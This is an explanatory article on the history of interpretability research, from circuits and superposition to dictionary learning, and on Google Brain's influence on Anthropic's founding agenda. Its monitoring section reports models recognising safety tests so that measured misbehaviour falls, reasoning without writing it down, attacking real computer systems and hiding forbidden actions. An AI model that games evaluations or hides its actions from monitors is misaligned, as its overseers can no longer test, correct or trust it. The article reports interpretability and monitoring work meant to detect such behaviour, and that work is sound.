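"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" compared its three claims about neural networks to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

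The researchers' most thorough evidence for the claim about features concerned curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers curves at a particular angle. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph that activated one of them, that neuron stopped responding and the one for the next angle started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their theory of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original. This is the most convincing of their seven tests, because a wrong theory would probably have produced a detector that didn't work. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues later devoted a whole article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), to these neurons. Feature visualization was now only one of seven tests, close to the modest role its critics later recommended.

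A car detector in a middle layer of GoogLeNet is a simple example of a circuit. It combines window detectors and wheel detectors from the previous layer, and it looks for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. With invented weights of 1 and −1, its activation would be

a = max(0, W_top − W_bottom + H_bottom − H_top)

where W and H are the activations of the window and wheel detectors in each half of the field. A car with windows at 3 and wheels at 4 gives 3 + 4 = 7. The same car upside down gives −7, which the formula turns into 0. A building with windows at 3 in both halves also gives 0, because the two cancel. A bicycle with wheels at 4 would still give 4, so this simplified detector would need more inputs to reject it. Anyone who understands a circuit this well should be able to predict what happens when a weight changes, and that makes the explanation testable.

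In the next layer, the network seemed to spread its car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, which Olah and colleagues called superposition. They suggested that this saved neurons, and that later layers could still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appeared together. But superposition also threatened the whole approach, because if two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

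Universality had the weakest evidence. The team had found curve detectors in several image networks, but it had compared only a few simple features and called the evidence "anecdotal".

### A framework for transformers

Anthropic's researchers could not simply repeat this work on language models, because a transformer has a different structure. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) begins with toy models of at most two layers, while GPT-3 has 96. These models kept attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, but left out the layers of ordinary neurons, which the researchers had had much less success in understanding.

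A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word in a text. Every layer reads from these lists and adds its results to them, and Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. Because the layers only add to it, researchers can write a small attention-only model as a sum of separate paths from input to output. The simplest path skips every layer:

scores for the next word = W_U W_E t

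Here t is the current word, W_E turns it into a list of numbers, and W_U turns that list into a score for every possible next word. This path can only represent which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Each attention head (one of several parts of an attention layer that work in parallel) adds another path. At position i it contributes

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_U W_O W_V W_E tⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to the word tⱼ at position j, and W_V and W_O determine what it copies from there. The two parts are separate, so researchers can study where a head looks apart from what it copies. Multiplying the four W matrices together gives a table of how much each earlier word raises or lowers the score of each possible next word. An earlier "keep", for example, can make "mind" more likely after "in". But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words the table has 2.5 billion entries,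 so even a one-layer model is hard to take in completely.

In two-layer models, the researchers found a two-step process that a single layer cannot perform. Suppose a text mentions "Lenn Tarvok", an invented name, and later has "Lenn" again. A head in the first layer adds to each word's list a record of the word before it, so the list for "Tarvok" includes "preceded by Lenn". At the second "Lenn", a head in the second layer uses that record to locate "Tarvok" and raises its score as the next word. Elhage and colleagues call this second head an induction head. It lets a model continue a pattern that has appeared only once, in the current text.

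This work moved away from studying single neurons because individual dimensions of the residual stream should have no meaning of their own. If someone rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

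The argument about rotation did not fully hold. A 2023 study found that individual coordinates do have special significance in practice, according to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where the team publishes its research. The researchers tentatively attributed this to a detail of the training algorithm.

### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data to find out when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions by giving them directions 120 degrees apart, each with length 1. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the activations point in that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero.

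| Features present | Raw readings | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

A feature that appears alone comes back perfectly, but two that appear together come back at half strength, an error that *Toy Models of Superposition* calls "interference". The arrangement therefore works only when features are rare. If each feature is present 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, it overlaps with another in about 2 percent of its appearances. If each is present half the time, it overlaps with another in 75 percent.

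In the trained networks, superposition appeared abruptly as the conditions changed, and the feature directions often pointed to the corners of regular shapes, like the triangle formed by the three directions above. The researchers also found evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which Goodfellow had worked on at Google. One of the main contributors, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, had worked at Google and coauthored Been Kim's paper on concept activation vectors.

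These experiments prove that superposition can happen when it is useful, but not that it caused the odd neurons in GoogLeNet, which had a much more complicated task.

### Dictionary learning

If a network does store its features in superposition, a researcher has to separate them before studying them. Anthropic's team did this by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each set of activations x with as few of them as possible. Its reconstruction is

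x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where b is a fixed starting point, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose b is zero, x is (1, 1), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two at strength 1 reconstruct x perfectly, and so does the third alone at strength 1.41. With λ = 0.2 the penalties are 0.40 and 0.28, so training favours the single feature. Training will also reduce that feature's strength to 1.31, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error this introduces.

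If the three directions in the example mean "red", "car" and "red car", the penalty favours the compound feature even when the original network treats colour and object separately. A dictionary can therefore be easy to read without matching the parts the network uses.

The idea came from neuroscience rather than from Google or OpenAI. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that learning a sparse code for photographs produces edge detectors similar to those in the brain. Olah's team was in touch with Olshausen by 2020, when *Zoom In* thanked him among the neuroscientists who had supported the work.

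In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of several sizes and mainly analysed one with 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. Some features responded specifically to Arabic script or DNA sequences, which no single neuron did. The median neuron scored 0 on an interpretability scale from 0 to 14.

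Seven months later the team published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which reported results for a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one of the model's middle layers. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers set its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is better evidence than a list of texts that activate the feature, because it shows that the feature affects what the model does. Other features concerned deception and insecure code.

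The dictionaries were still incomplete. Roughly 65 percent of the features in the largest one never activated in a large sample of text, which left about 12 million in use. The reconstructions also missed up to a third of the variation in the activations, and the missing part might have been important.

### Circuit tracing

A dictionary lists features but not the connections between them. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method for following the steps a model takes in answering one prompt, and a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

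The researchers trained a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to later ones, and the training again combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. For a given prompt, they fixed the attention weights at the values the model had computed, so each feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation times the weight between them. Olah's 2018 method for attributing a decision to units used almost the same formula as an approximation. The formula is exact for the substitute, but the substitute approximates the real model.

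When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas, which then helped produce the answer "Austin". The researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the state as an intermediate step, which could not have been learned from the answer alone.

The team obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. It also held the attention weights fixed, so it could not explain why the model attended to particular parts of a prompt. In July 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace attention and a study of how substitutes of this kind can reproduce a model's outputs by a different mechanism.

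### A dispute about neurons

By November 2026 Cammarata, a coauthor of *Zoom In*, had concluded that the team had misread its original evidence for superposition. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that no later part of GoogLeNet reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car. It says that Cammarata and Olah found this circuit in 2019 and that Cammarata never saw another of its kind.

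Cammarata now blames the messy neurons in GoogLeNet's later layers on faults in its architecture and on weak tools. The essay reports that after some ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Language models also look more orderly than they did in 2023. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, roughly 90 percent of the cases examined had one main job. (Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.)

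Many of a neuron's apparently unrelated meanings may also have an ordinary explanation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think these meanings had been packed together arbitrarily.

If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a dictionary. The retrained image network is strong evidence about GoogLeNet, because only the design changed. The evidence about language models is weaker because, as Cammarata acknowledges, the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the interpretability company that produced the results.

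testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied that the original purpose of the research was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. A neuron that is easy to interpret on ordinary text could respond quite differently to an unusual prompt. Even if all neurons are readable, the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it, so Cammarata's findings don't remove every reason to use dictionaries.

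### From explanation to monitoring

Anthropic's priorities were changing for more practical reasons. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0 percent because the model had become good at recognising tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented this recognition and subtracted it, which raised the rate to roughly 8 percent. The team was able to correct a misleading safety test without fully understanding the network.

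In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for translating activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model under study describes a set of activations in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as in dictionary learning, but uses text instead of a list of features. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so.

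This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods. They also found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which concepts a model is representing partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one linear map for each layer, but some positions add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activations, fitted a separate map to each group and combined the maps using learned weights, which mostly discarded the poor maps. In their tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

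*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) made the change of direction official on 3 December 2026. The team had concentrated on a long-term plan to break networks into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. It now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with broader studies of how models think.

Lindsey considers interpretability work urgent because developers look for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need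 to know what led them to do so.

Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its first listed author, Neel Nanda, had worked on Anthropic's 2021 framework for transformers. The two competing groups reached the same conclusion, which is fairly good evidence that full explanation was harder than they had hoped, though their close contact means they did not reach it independently.

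### Continuation or new start?

| | Google, 2015–2018 | OpenAI, 2018–2020 | Anthropic, 2021–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks studied | Image networks | Mostly image networks | Mostly language models |
| What researchers examined | Units and groups of units | Neurons and the weights between them | Attention heads, then directions from dictionaries |
| Main method | Generating images | Reading weights, with images as one check | Matrix analysis, dictionaries, tracing, translation into text |
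| Where they published | *Distill* and Google's blog | *Distill* | Anthropic's own website |

The argument for continuity with the work at Google is strongest for the OpenAI years. *Zoom In* had six authors, and at least three of them, Olah, Carter and Ludwig Schubert, had worked on interpretability at Google. The paper examined the same network they had studied there, and said that all their work on it was "indebted to Alex Mordvintsev", who wrote DeepDream. Even the turn away from single neurons came partly from Google, where Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert already suspected in 2017 that single units might be the wrong parts to study.

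Anthropic's team also kept much of *Distill*'s publishing style, with web articles that include interactive diagrams and statements of who did what. The team also posts rough results for other researchers to build on. In its October 2026 update, it asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Olah had wanted to share results this way when he left Google.

The case for calling this work a new start is that its methods changed. Generating images gradually became less central, partly because the technique does not transfer well to language. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change a word in such small steps. Analyzing transformers required new mathematics, and dictionary learning came from neuroscience. Most of the people changed as well. The 2021 paper on transformers has 25 authors, of whom only a few, including Olah, Amodei and Brown,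 are known to have worked at Google Brain. The 2026 paper on translating activations into text has 20 authors, and Olah is not one of them.

The evidence suggests that the interpretability work was continuous up to 2020 and that the technical programme was largely new after that. Researchers searched for features in both periods, and since Olah worked in both, Anthropic very likely took that search from the earlier work. But language researchers elsewhere had similar aims, so people would probably have applied some kind of interpretability to language models without him. Google's lasting contribution was a research question and several of the people who first pursued it. Anthropic's researchers developed most of their present tools after leaving Google, or without ever having worked there.

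## How much of Anthropic's founding research agenda came from Google Brain

Interpretability was only one part of the agenda Anthropic started with. Anthropic (2021) named seven pieces of earlier research by members of its team when it announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021. Google Brain published one of the seven, and none of their main ideas first appeared there. But the core teams behind three of them had first worked together at Google, so Google Brain's share depends heavily on whether one counts publications, ideas or teams.

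### The seven works Anthropic named

The seven were GPT-3, circuits, multimodal neurons, scaling laws, AI and Compute, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and learning from human preferences. Anthropic said it would now work on making large models more reliable, developing tools to interpret them, and finding ways to build human feedback into their development and use. The list was partly an advertisement to investors and recruits, so it probably overrepresents famous work. But it dates from the company's first months, so it is better evidence of the founding agenda than the founders' later recollections.

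"AI and Compute," a 2018 OpenAI post by Amodei and a colleague, measured how fast the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing. Multimodal neurons are units in a network that respond to the same subject, such as a famous person, in photographs, drawings and written words. OpenAI researchers described them in 2021 and compared them to cells that neuroscientists had found in human patients in 2005.

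| Work | Published from | Main idea first stated | Core team first worked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | OpenAI, with GPT-2 | OpenAI |
| Circuits (2020) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Google |
| Multimodal neurons (2021) | OpenAI | Neuroscience | Google |
| Scaling laws (2020) | OpenAI | Baidu, after hints elsewhere | OpenAI |
| AI and Compute (2018) | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) | Google Brain, with three other institutions | Earlier research outside Google | Google Brain |
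| Learning from human preferences (2017) | OpenAI and DeepMind | University research | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Google Brain's share | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The zero in the middle column is the most debatable result. It depends on taking GPT-3's main idea to be the discovery that a large language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Amodei recalled in a 2023 interview (Amodei and Midha) that GPT-2 already did this in 2019, when it translated English into bad French after seeing five examples. Someone who thinks the transformer was the main idea would credit Google Brain instead. One could also credit Google Brain with the question behind circuits, which Olah had pursued there for years, and with the decision to present AI safety as a set of practical machine learning problems. That would raise the count to three of seven.

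Multimodal neurons counts for Google in the third column because three of its eight authors, Olah, Shan Carter and Ludwig Schubert, had studied interpretability together there. If at least half of a team had to come from Google, the column's count would fall to two.

Grouping the works by line of research also changes the result, because Anthropic listed three works on scale (GPT-3, scaling laws, and AI and Compute) and two on interpretability. This leaves four lines: scale, interpretability, accidents and human feedback. Google Brain published the work in one of the four, and the core teams behind two of the four first worked together at Google.

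Google's share also depends on which works Anthropic chose to list. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in March 2022, Daniela Amodei added DeepDream to the work the team was known for. Including DeepDream would bring Google's share to two of eight works, though the engineer who wrote it was not at Google Brain.

### Learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the basis of RLHF, which Anthropic and its competitors use to train their chatbots. The paper dealt with goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a score, such as getting a robot to scramble an egg. A second network, the reward model, learned the score from people's choices.

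Three processes run at the same time:

- The system acts in a game or simulation, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
- A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
- The reward model adjusts its weights so that its predictions agree with the choices so far.

To compare two clips, A and B, the reward model predicts a reward for each moment and adds up the rewards in each clip. If the totals are R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

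P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If R_A is 2 and R_B is 1, then P(A) is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Training minimises the sum of −ln P over the clips people chose. This pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Picking B therefore changes the weights more, raising the reward for B and lowering it for A. Adding 10 to both totals would leave the probability unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them.

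People sometimes press the wrong button. If the totals differed by 10 and the person chose the clip with the lower total, that choice would add about 10 to the sum and could distort the model badly. The researchers therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. The probability of any choice then can't fall below 5 percent, and no single choice can add more than about 3.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons by people gave results nearly as good as training on the true score. Atari games were harder, and in one of them the system never got past the first level. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and that the computing would cost about $25.

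"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) lists none of its six authors as Google Brain employees. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind, the London laboratory through which Google helped create RLHF. Tom Brown gave only a private email address, which is consistent with his being between his first period at OpenAI and his time at Google Brain.

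The idea predated both laboratories' involvement. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed "the same basic approach" as studies that Riad Akrour and others published in 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting choices was close to that of another 2012 study. The probability formula is a standard statistical model from 1952, similar to the one behind chess ratings. Christiano and colleagues' contribution was to make the method work with deep networks on much more complicated tasks.

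Google Brain's influence is visible in the researchers' motivation. They cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" among the sources of their concern about systems that pursue the wrong goal, and again when a system did so. In one test, they fitted the reward model only to choices from the start of training. A system playing the table tennis game Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept rallies going endlessly. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the system learns. They also used TensorFlow, Google Brain's software, but so did many researchers with no other connection to Google.

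Amodei has called himself "one of the coinventors" of RLHF at OpenAI. He had been interested in scalable oversight since his time at Google Brain, but the published evidence supports his account that RLHF was invented at OpenAI.

### Scaling laws, from Baidu to OpenAI

Amodei first saw the pattern behind the scaling laws before he worked at Google. At Baidu he helped build the speech recogniser that Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, described. (His name comes first because the authors are in alphabetical order.) The Baidu team trained the same network on different amounts of recorded speech and measured the share of words it got wrong:

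| Hours of speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% |

The team described this as a power law, in which multiplying the data by a given amount always cuts the error by the same proportion. They said every tenfold increase in data cut the error by about 40 percent. The results fit this well from 1,200 hours upwards, where the error fell by 39 percent, but going from 120 to 1,200 hours cut it by 53 percent, so the law was only approximate. Larger networks also did steadily better, up to the largest the team tried.

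Amodei told Big Technology that the work "had a big impact on me, because I saw these very smooth trends". The paper appeared in December 2015, after he had joined Google Brain, but it reported research done at Baidu.

His former colleagues took the idea further. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and found that in all four, error fell as a power law as the training data grew. Better network designs lowered the error but didn't change how fast it fell. The paper cited Deep Speech 2 as a forerunner, along with a 2001 language study whose results also looked like a power law. Earlier in 2017, a Google team had measured the effect of more data on image recognition but described the improvement as logarithmic, which Hestness and colleagues found curious.

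*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that these studies could not predict how well a particular model would do, although they showed that power laws existed. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a much larger model needed that prediction.

At OpenAI, Amodei had meanwhile turned the pattern into a general theory. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017. In it, he argued that clever new methods matter much less than a few basic factors, such as computing power, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, and a goal that stays useful as the system grows. He also recalls that the first GPT model had just come out, which would date the document to 2018. In either case, he wrote it after leaving Google.

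Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied the measurements for language. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, and found that with enough data

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights, N_c is a constant, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so it falls by 5 percent. For the hundredfold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the formula gives 100^−0.076, or about 0.70, a loss 30 percent lower. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

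Despite these small returns, the researchers argued for building large models because the trend was predictable and showed no sign of ending within the range they had tested. They recommended using most of any extra computing power to make models larger. With ten times as much computing power, they advised making the model about five times larger and using only twice as much data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to models like GPT-3.

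The advice had changed by 2023, when Amodei was telling Midha that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the computing power. DeepMind researchers had published evidence for an equal split the year before. The formula also needs a minimum loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds one and treats scaling laws as fits to particular experiments rather than universal laws.

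Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the 2020 paper, which had ten authors. Kaplan and McCandlish led it, Brown helped write the transformer software, and Dario Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". Kaplan and colleagues also thanked Olah and Jack Clark for discussions and comments. Daniela Amodei is the only founder the paper does not mention. The team named the 2017 Baidu study as one of the two closest to their own.

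Amodei therefore had the idea of scaling before he joined Google Brain and still held it when he left. Google Brain's main contribution was the transformer, the network whose performance the OpenAI team measured.

### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is missing from the launch list because Anthropic had not yet published it. The method trains a model to follow a short list of written principles, with another model doing much of the judging that people do in RLHF. In the conversation Anthropic published, one founder remembers Kaplan saying at the company's start that "we're just gonna write a constitution for a language model", which sounded "incredibly crazy at the time". Another speaker, almost certainly Kaplan, says he and Amodei had talked about the idea "for a while", so it may date back to their last months at OpenAI.

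The early versions were complicated. The version in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) has two stages. In the first, the researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it requests designed to provoke harmful replies. They then ask it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and to rewrite it. After several rounds with different principles, they train the model on the rewritten answers.

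The second stage is RLHF with a model, instead of people, judging harmlessness. The model being trained produces two answers to each request, and another model chooses, in a multiple-choice format, which one better fits a principle. A preference model learns from these choices, just as the 2017 reward model learned from people's choices between clips, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score well on the preference model. People still made about 43 percent of the choices, since the researchers used 135,296 human comparisons to teach helpfulness and 182,831 model comparisons to teach harmlessness.

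At a given level of helpfulness, people judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. It also rarely refused without explaining why. But too much training made it preachy, and it began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. The researchers recognised this as an example of Goodhart's law, which also underlies much of the reward hacking that Amodei and Olah had described in 2016.

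Bai and colleagues called their method an extension of RLHF, cited the 2017 paper and thanked Christiano for discussions. They acknowledged earlier work in which models criticised their own answers, and DeepMind's division of harmlessness into separate rules for its chatbot Sparrow. They also compared their work to LaMDA, a Google chatbot trained partly on human ratings. Their contribution statement credits Kaplan with developing the main ideas in discussion with three colleagues. The clearest line of influence therefore runs from university research through OpenAI and DeepMind to Anthropic.

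Google Brain's part was to help state the problem. One aim of constitutional AI was to let people supervise models with fewer but better judgements, which is very close to the 2016 paper's idea of scalable oversight. Even that part of the paper drew heavily on Christiano's earlier writing.

### Anthropic's first papers

If the launch list reflected the real agenda, Anthropic's early papers should follow the same lines. Ten of those from 2021 and 2022 can be sorted as follows, though the company published others:

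| Line of research | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and oversight | 5 | A first study of simple alignment methods, a "helpful and harmless" assistant, attacks by human testers, scalable oversight, constitutional AI |
| Interpretability | 3 | The framework for transformers, induction heads, superposition |
| Scaling | 1 | Why large models improve smoothly overall but gain some abilities suddenly |
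| Other | 1 | Whether models can tell when their answers are right |

The three interpretability papers belong to the line of research most strongly connected to Google Brain. The paper on scalable oversight could be a fourth, since it takes up a problem of the same name from the 2016 list. That puts Google Brain's share of the early papers at 30 to 40 percent, close to the three of seven in the last column of the launch table. This share measures where the lines of research had roots, not where the work was done. Most of the methods in the interpretability papers were new.

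When Anthropic announced a later $580 million funding round, it described two main results so far: progress in reverse engineering language models, and methods for making them more helpful and harmless. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Daniela Amodei called large models the "central pillar" of the company, with research on interpretability, human feedback, social effects and scaling organized around them. Of these, only interpretability had grown out of work at Google Brain.

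The accident problems described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had become less prominent. None of the ten papers is mainly about side effects or safe exploration, which apply more to robots than to chatbots. This weakens the case that the agenda came from Google Brain, because "Concrete Problems" was the only listed work that Google Brain published and was among those Anthropic followed least closely.

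### What a list of papers leaves out

Google Brain could have had a large influence on the agenda that the table doesn't show, because research agendas depend on more than published ideas. People also learn from colleagues which questions are worth asking, whom to trust and what good work looks like, and they seldom cite those colleagues for it. Both Amodeis mentioned Google Brain in 2022 when they explained how the team knew one another.

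The reply is most convincing for Olah, who spent the first years of his research career at Google Brain. It is also plausible for the founders' preference for experiments over theory. In 2022 Amodei described current models as a "laboratory" for studying the dangers of future ones. The 2016 paper had taken much the same approach.

Other habits have better-documented origins outside Google Brain. Amodei's confidence in scale came from Baidu. Midha observed that four of the seven founders had a background in physics. In the conversation published by Anthropic, one of them contrasted the ambition of physics with AI research, where he recalled people being "psychologically damaged" by the field's earlier failures and reluctant to propose anything ambitious. He was describing the whole field, which included Google Brain.

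Personal contacts are just as hard to credit to one employer. Amodei and Christiano had worked together on the 2016 paper, but they also knew each other outside work. In late 2022 they discussed whether developers should at some point stop enlarging their models until they had solved particular safety problems. That conversation, which no list of papers would include, led to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which sets thresholds at which the company must test its models and strengthen its precautions.

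The reply also applies to the founders' other workplaces. If Google Brain shaped Amodei's judgement in ways that don't show up in citations, his much longer time at OpenAI probably shaped it more. Kaplan, who was central to both the scaling laws and constitutional AI, is not known to have worked at Google, so he could have picked up Google Brain's habits only from colleagues.

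## Whether the Google Brain Residency trained safety researchers for OpenAI and Anthropic

At least six former members of the Google Brain Residency have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and four of them seem to have done safety research there. The programme taught deep learning research in general. After the residency, most of the six spent years at Google or in a doctorate before joining either company.

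### How the residency worked

Google launched the residency in October 2015, two months before OpenAI announced its founding. The first residents arrived in June 2016 (Dean and Phillips, 2017, *Google Brain Residency Program*), the same month that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. Google chose 27 people from more than 2,200 applicants (Dean, 2017, *The Google Brain Team*), or about 1.2 percent. Some residents had just finished a first degree, while others had doctorates or years in industry, and their fields ranged from physics to neuroscience.

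Jasmine Collins, a 2016 resident, recalled in an interview with Google (2017) finding the programme the day before applications closed and turning a graduate school essay into a cover letter within the hour. Applicants had one interview on coding and one on research. Collins thought the research interview had gone badly and that only an enthusiastic proposal for work at Google had saved the application.

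According to Google's programme page, residents began with two weeks of orientation and introductory classes, then a one-week project. After that they chose longer projects, from a list or from their own ideas, and worked with one or more mentors. In *My Year at Brain*, Raffel compared the residency to "spending a year in a PhD", but in a laboratory of hundreds of people where it was easy to run experiments on dozens or hundreds of processors.

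*all-about-ai-residency* (ankitshah009, 2018), a volunteer's guide to AI residency programmes, describes Google's residents as full-time employees on a fixed one-year term. The programme page does not give a salary.

| Class | Residents | Changes to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 27 | First class, in Mountain View, California |
| 2017 | 35 | Google renamed it the Google AI Residency during the year |
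| 2018 | Unconfirmed | Residents joined research teams in Google's offices worldwide |
| 2019 | Probably nearly 100 | Nine locations |
| 2020 | Unconfirmed | Residents could extend their stay to 18 months |

Google (2018) explained that the new name reflected a decision to place residents in other research groups as well as Google Brain. *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (Meckley, 2019), the source of the 2019 figure, reports growth to "nearly 100 residents from nine locations", but it is unclear whether that means one class or everyone so far. The volunteer's guide also lists nine locations for the 2019 class, including Accra, Tel Aviv and Zürich, so the figure probably describes that class alone. If the 2018 class had between 35 and 100 members, Google took in roughly 200 to 260 residents over the first four years.

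Google (2019) invited applications for a fifth class, to start in 2020. The guide lists no Google residency for 2021 or later, though in Taro's *AI Residency Interview Experience* (2021) one applicant described interviewing for a place in Canada. Google seems to have ended the programme around then with little announcement. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* now offers paid internships of 12 to 24 weeks, but only to people enrolled at a university, whereas the residency had also been open to people changing careers.

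### What residents studied

By September 2017 the first class of residents had written more than 40 accepted papers, according to Google (2017), or about one and a half per person. Few were about safety. Of the 14 papers that Dean and Phillips list as submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, only two come close to the subject. One presented a language model designed to be easier to interpret, and the other a way for robots to learn goals from demonstrations, without anyone having to define a score. The rest covered subjects such as designing better networks and generating images.

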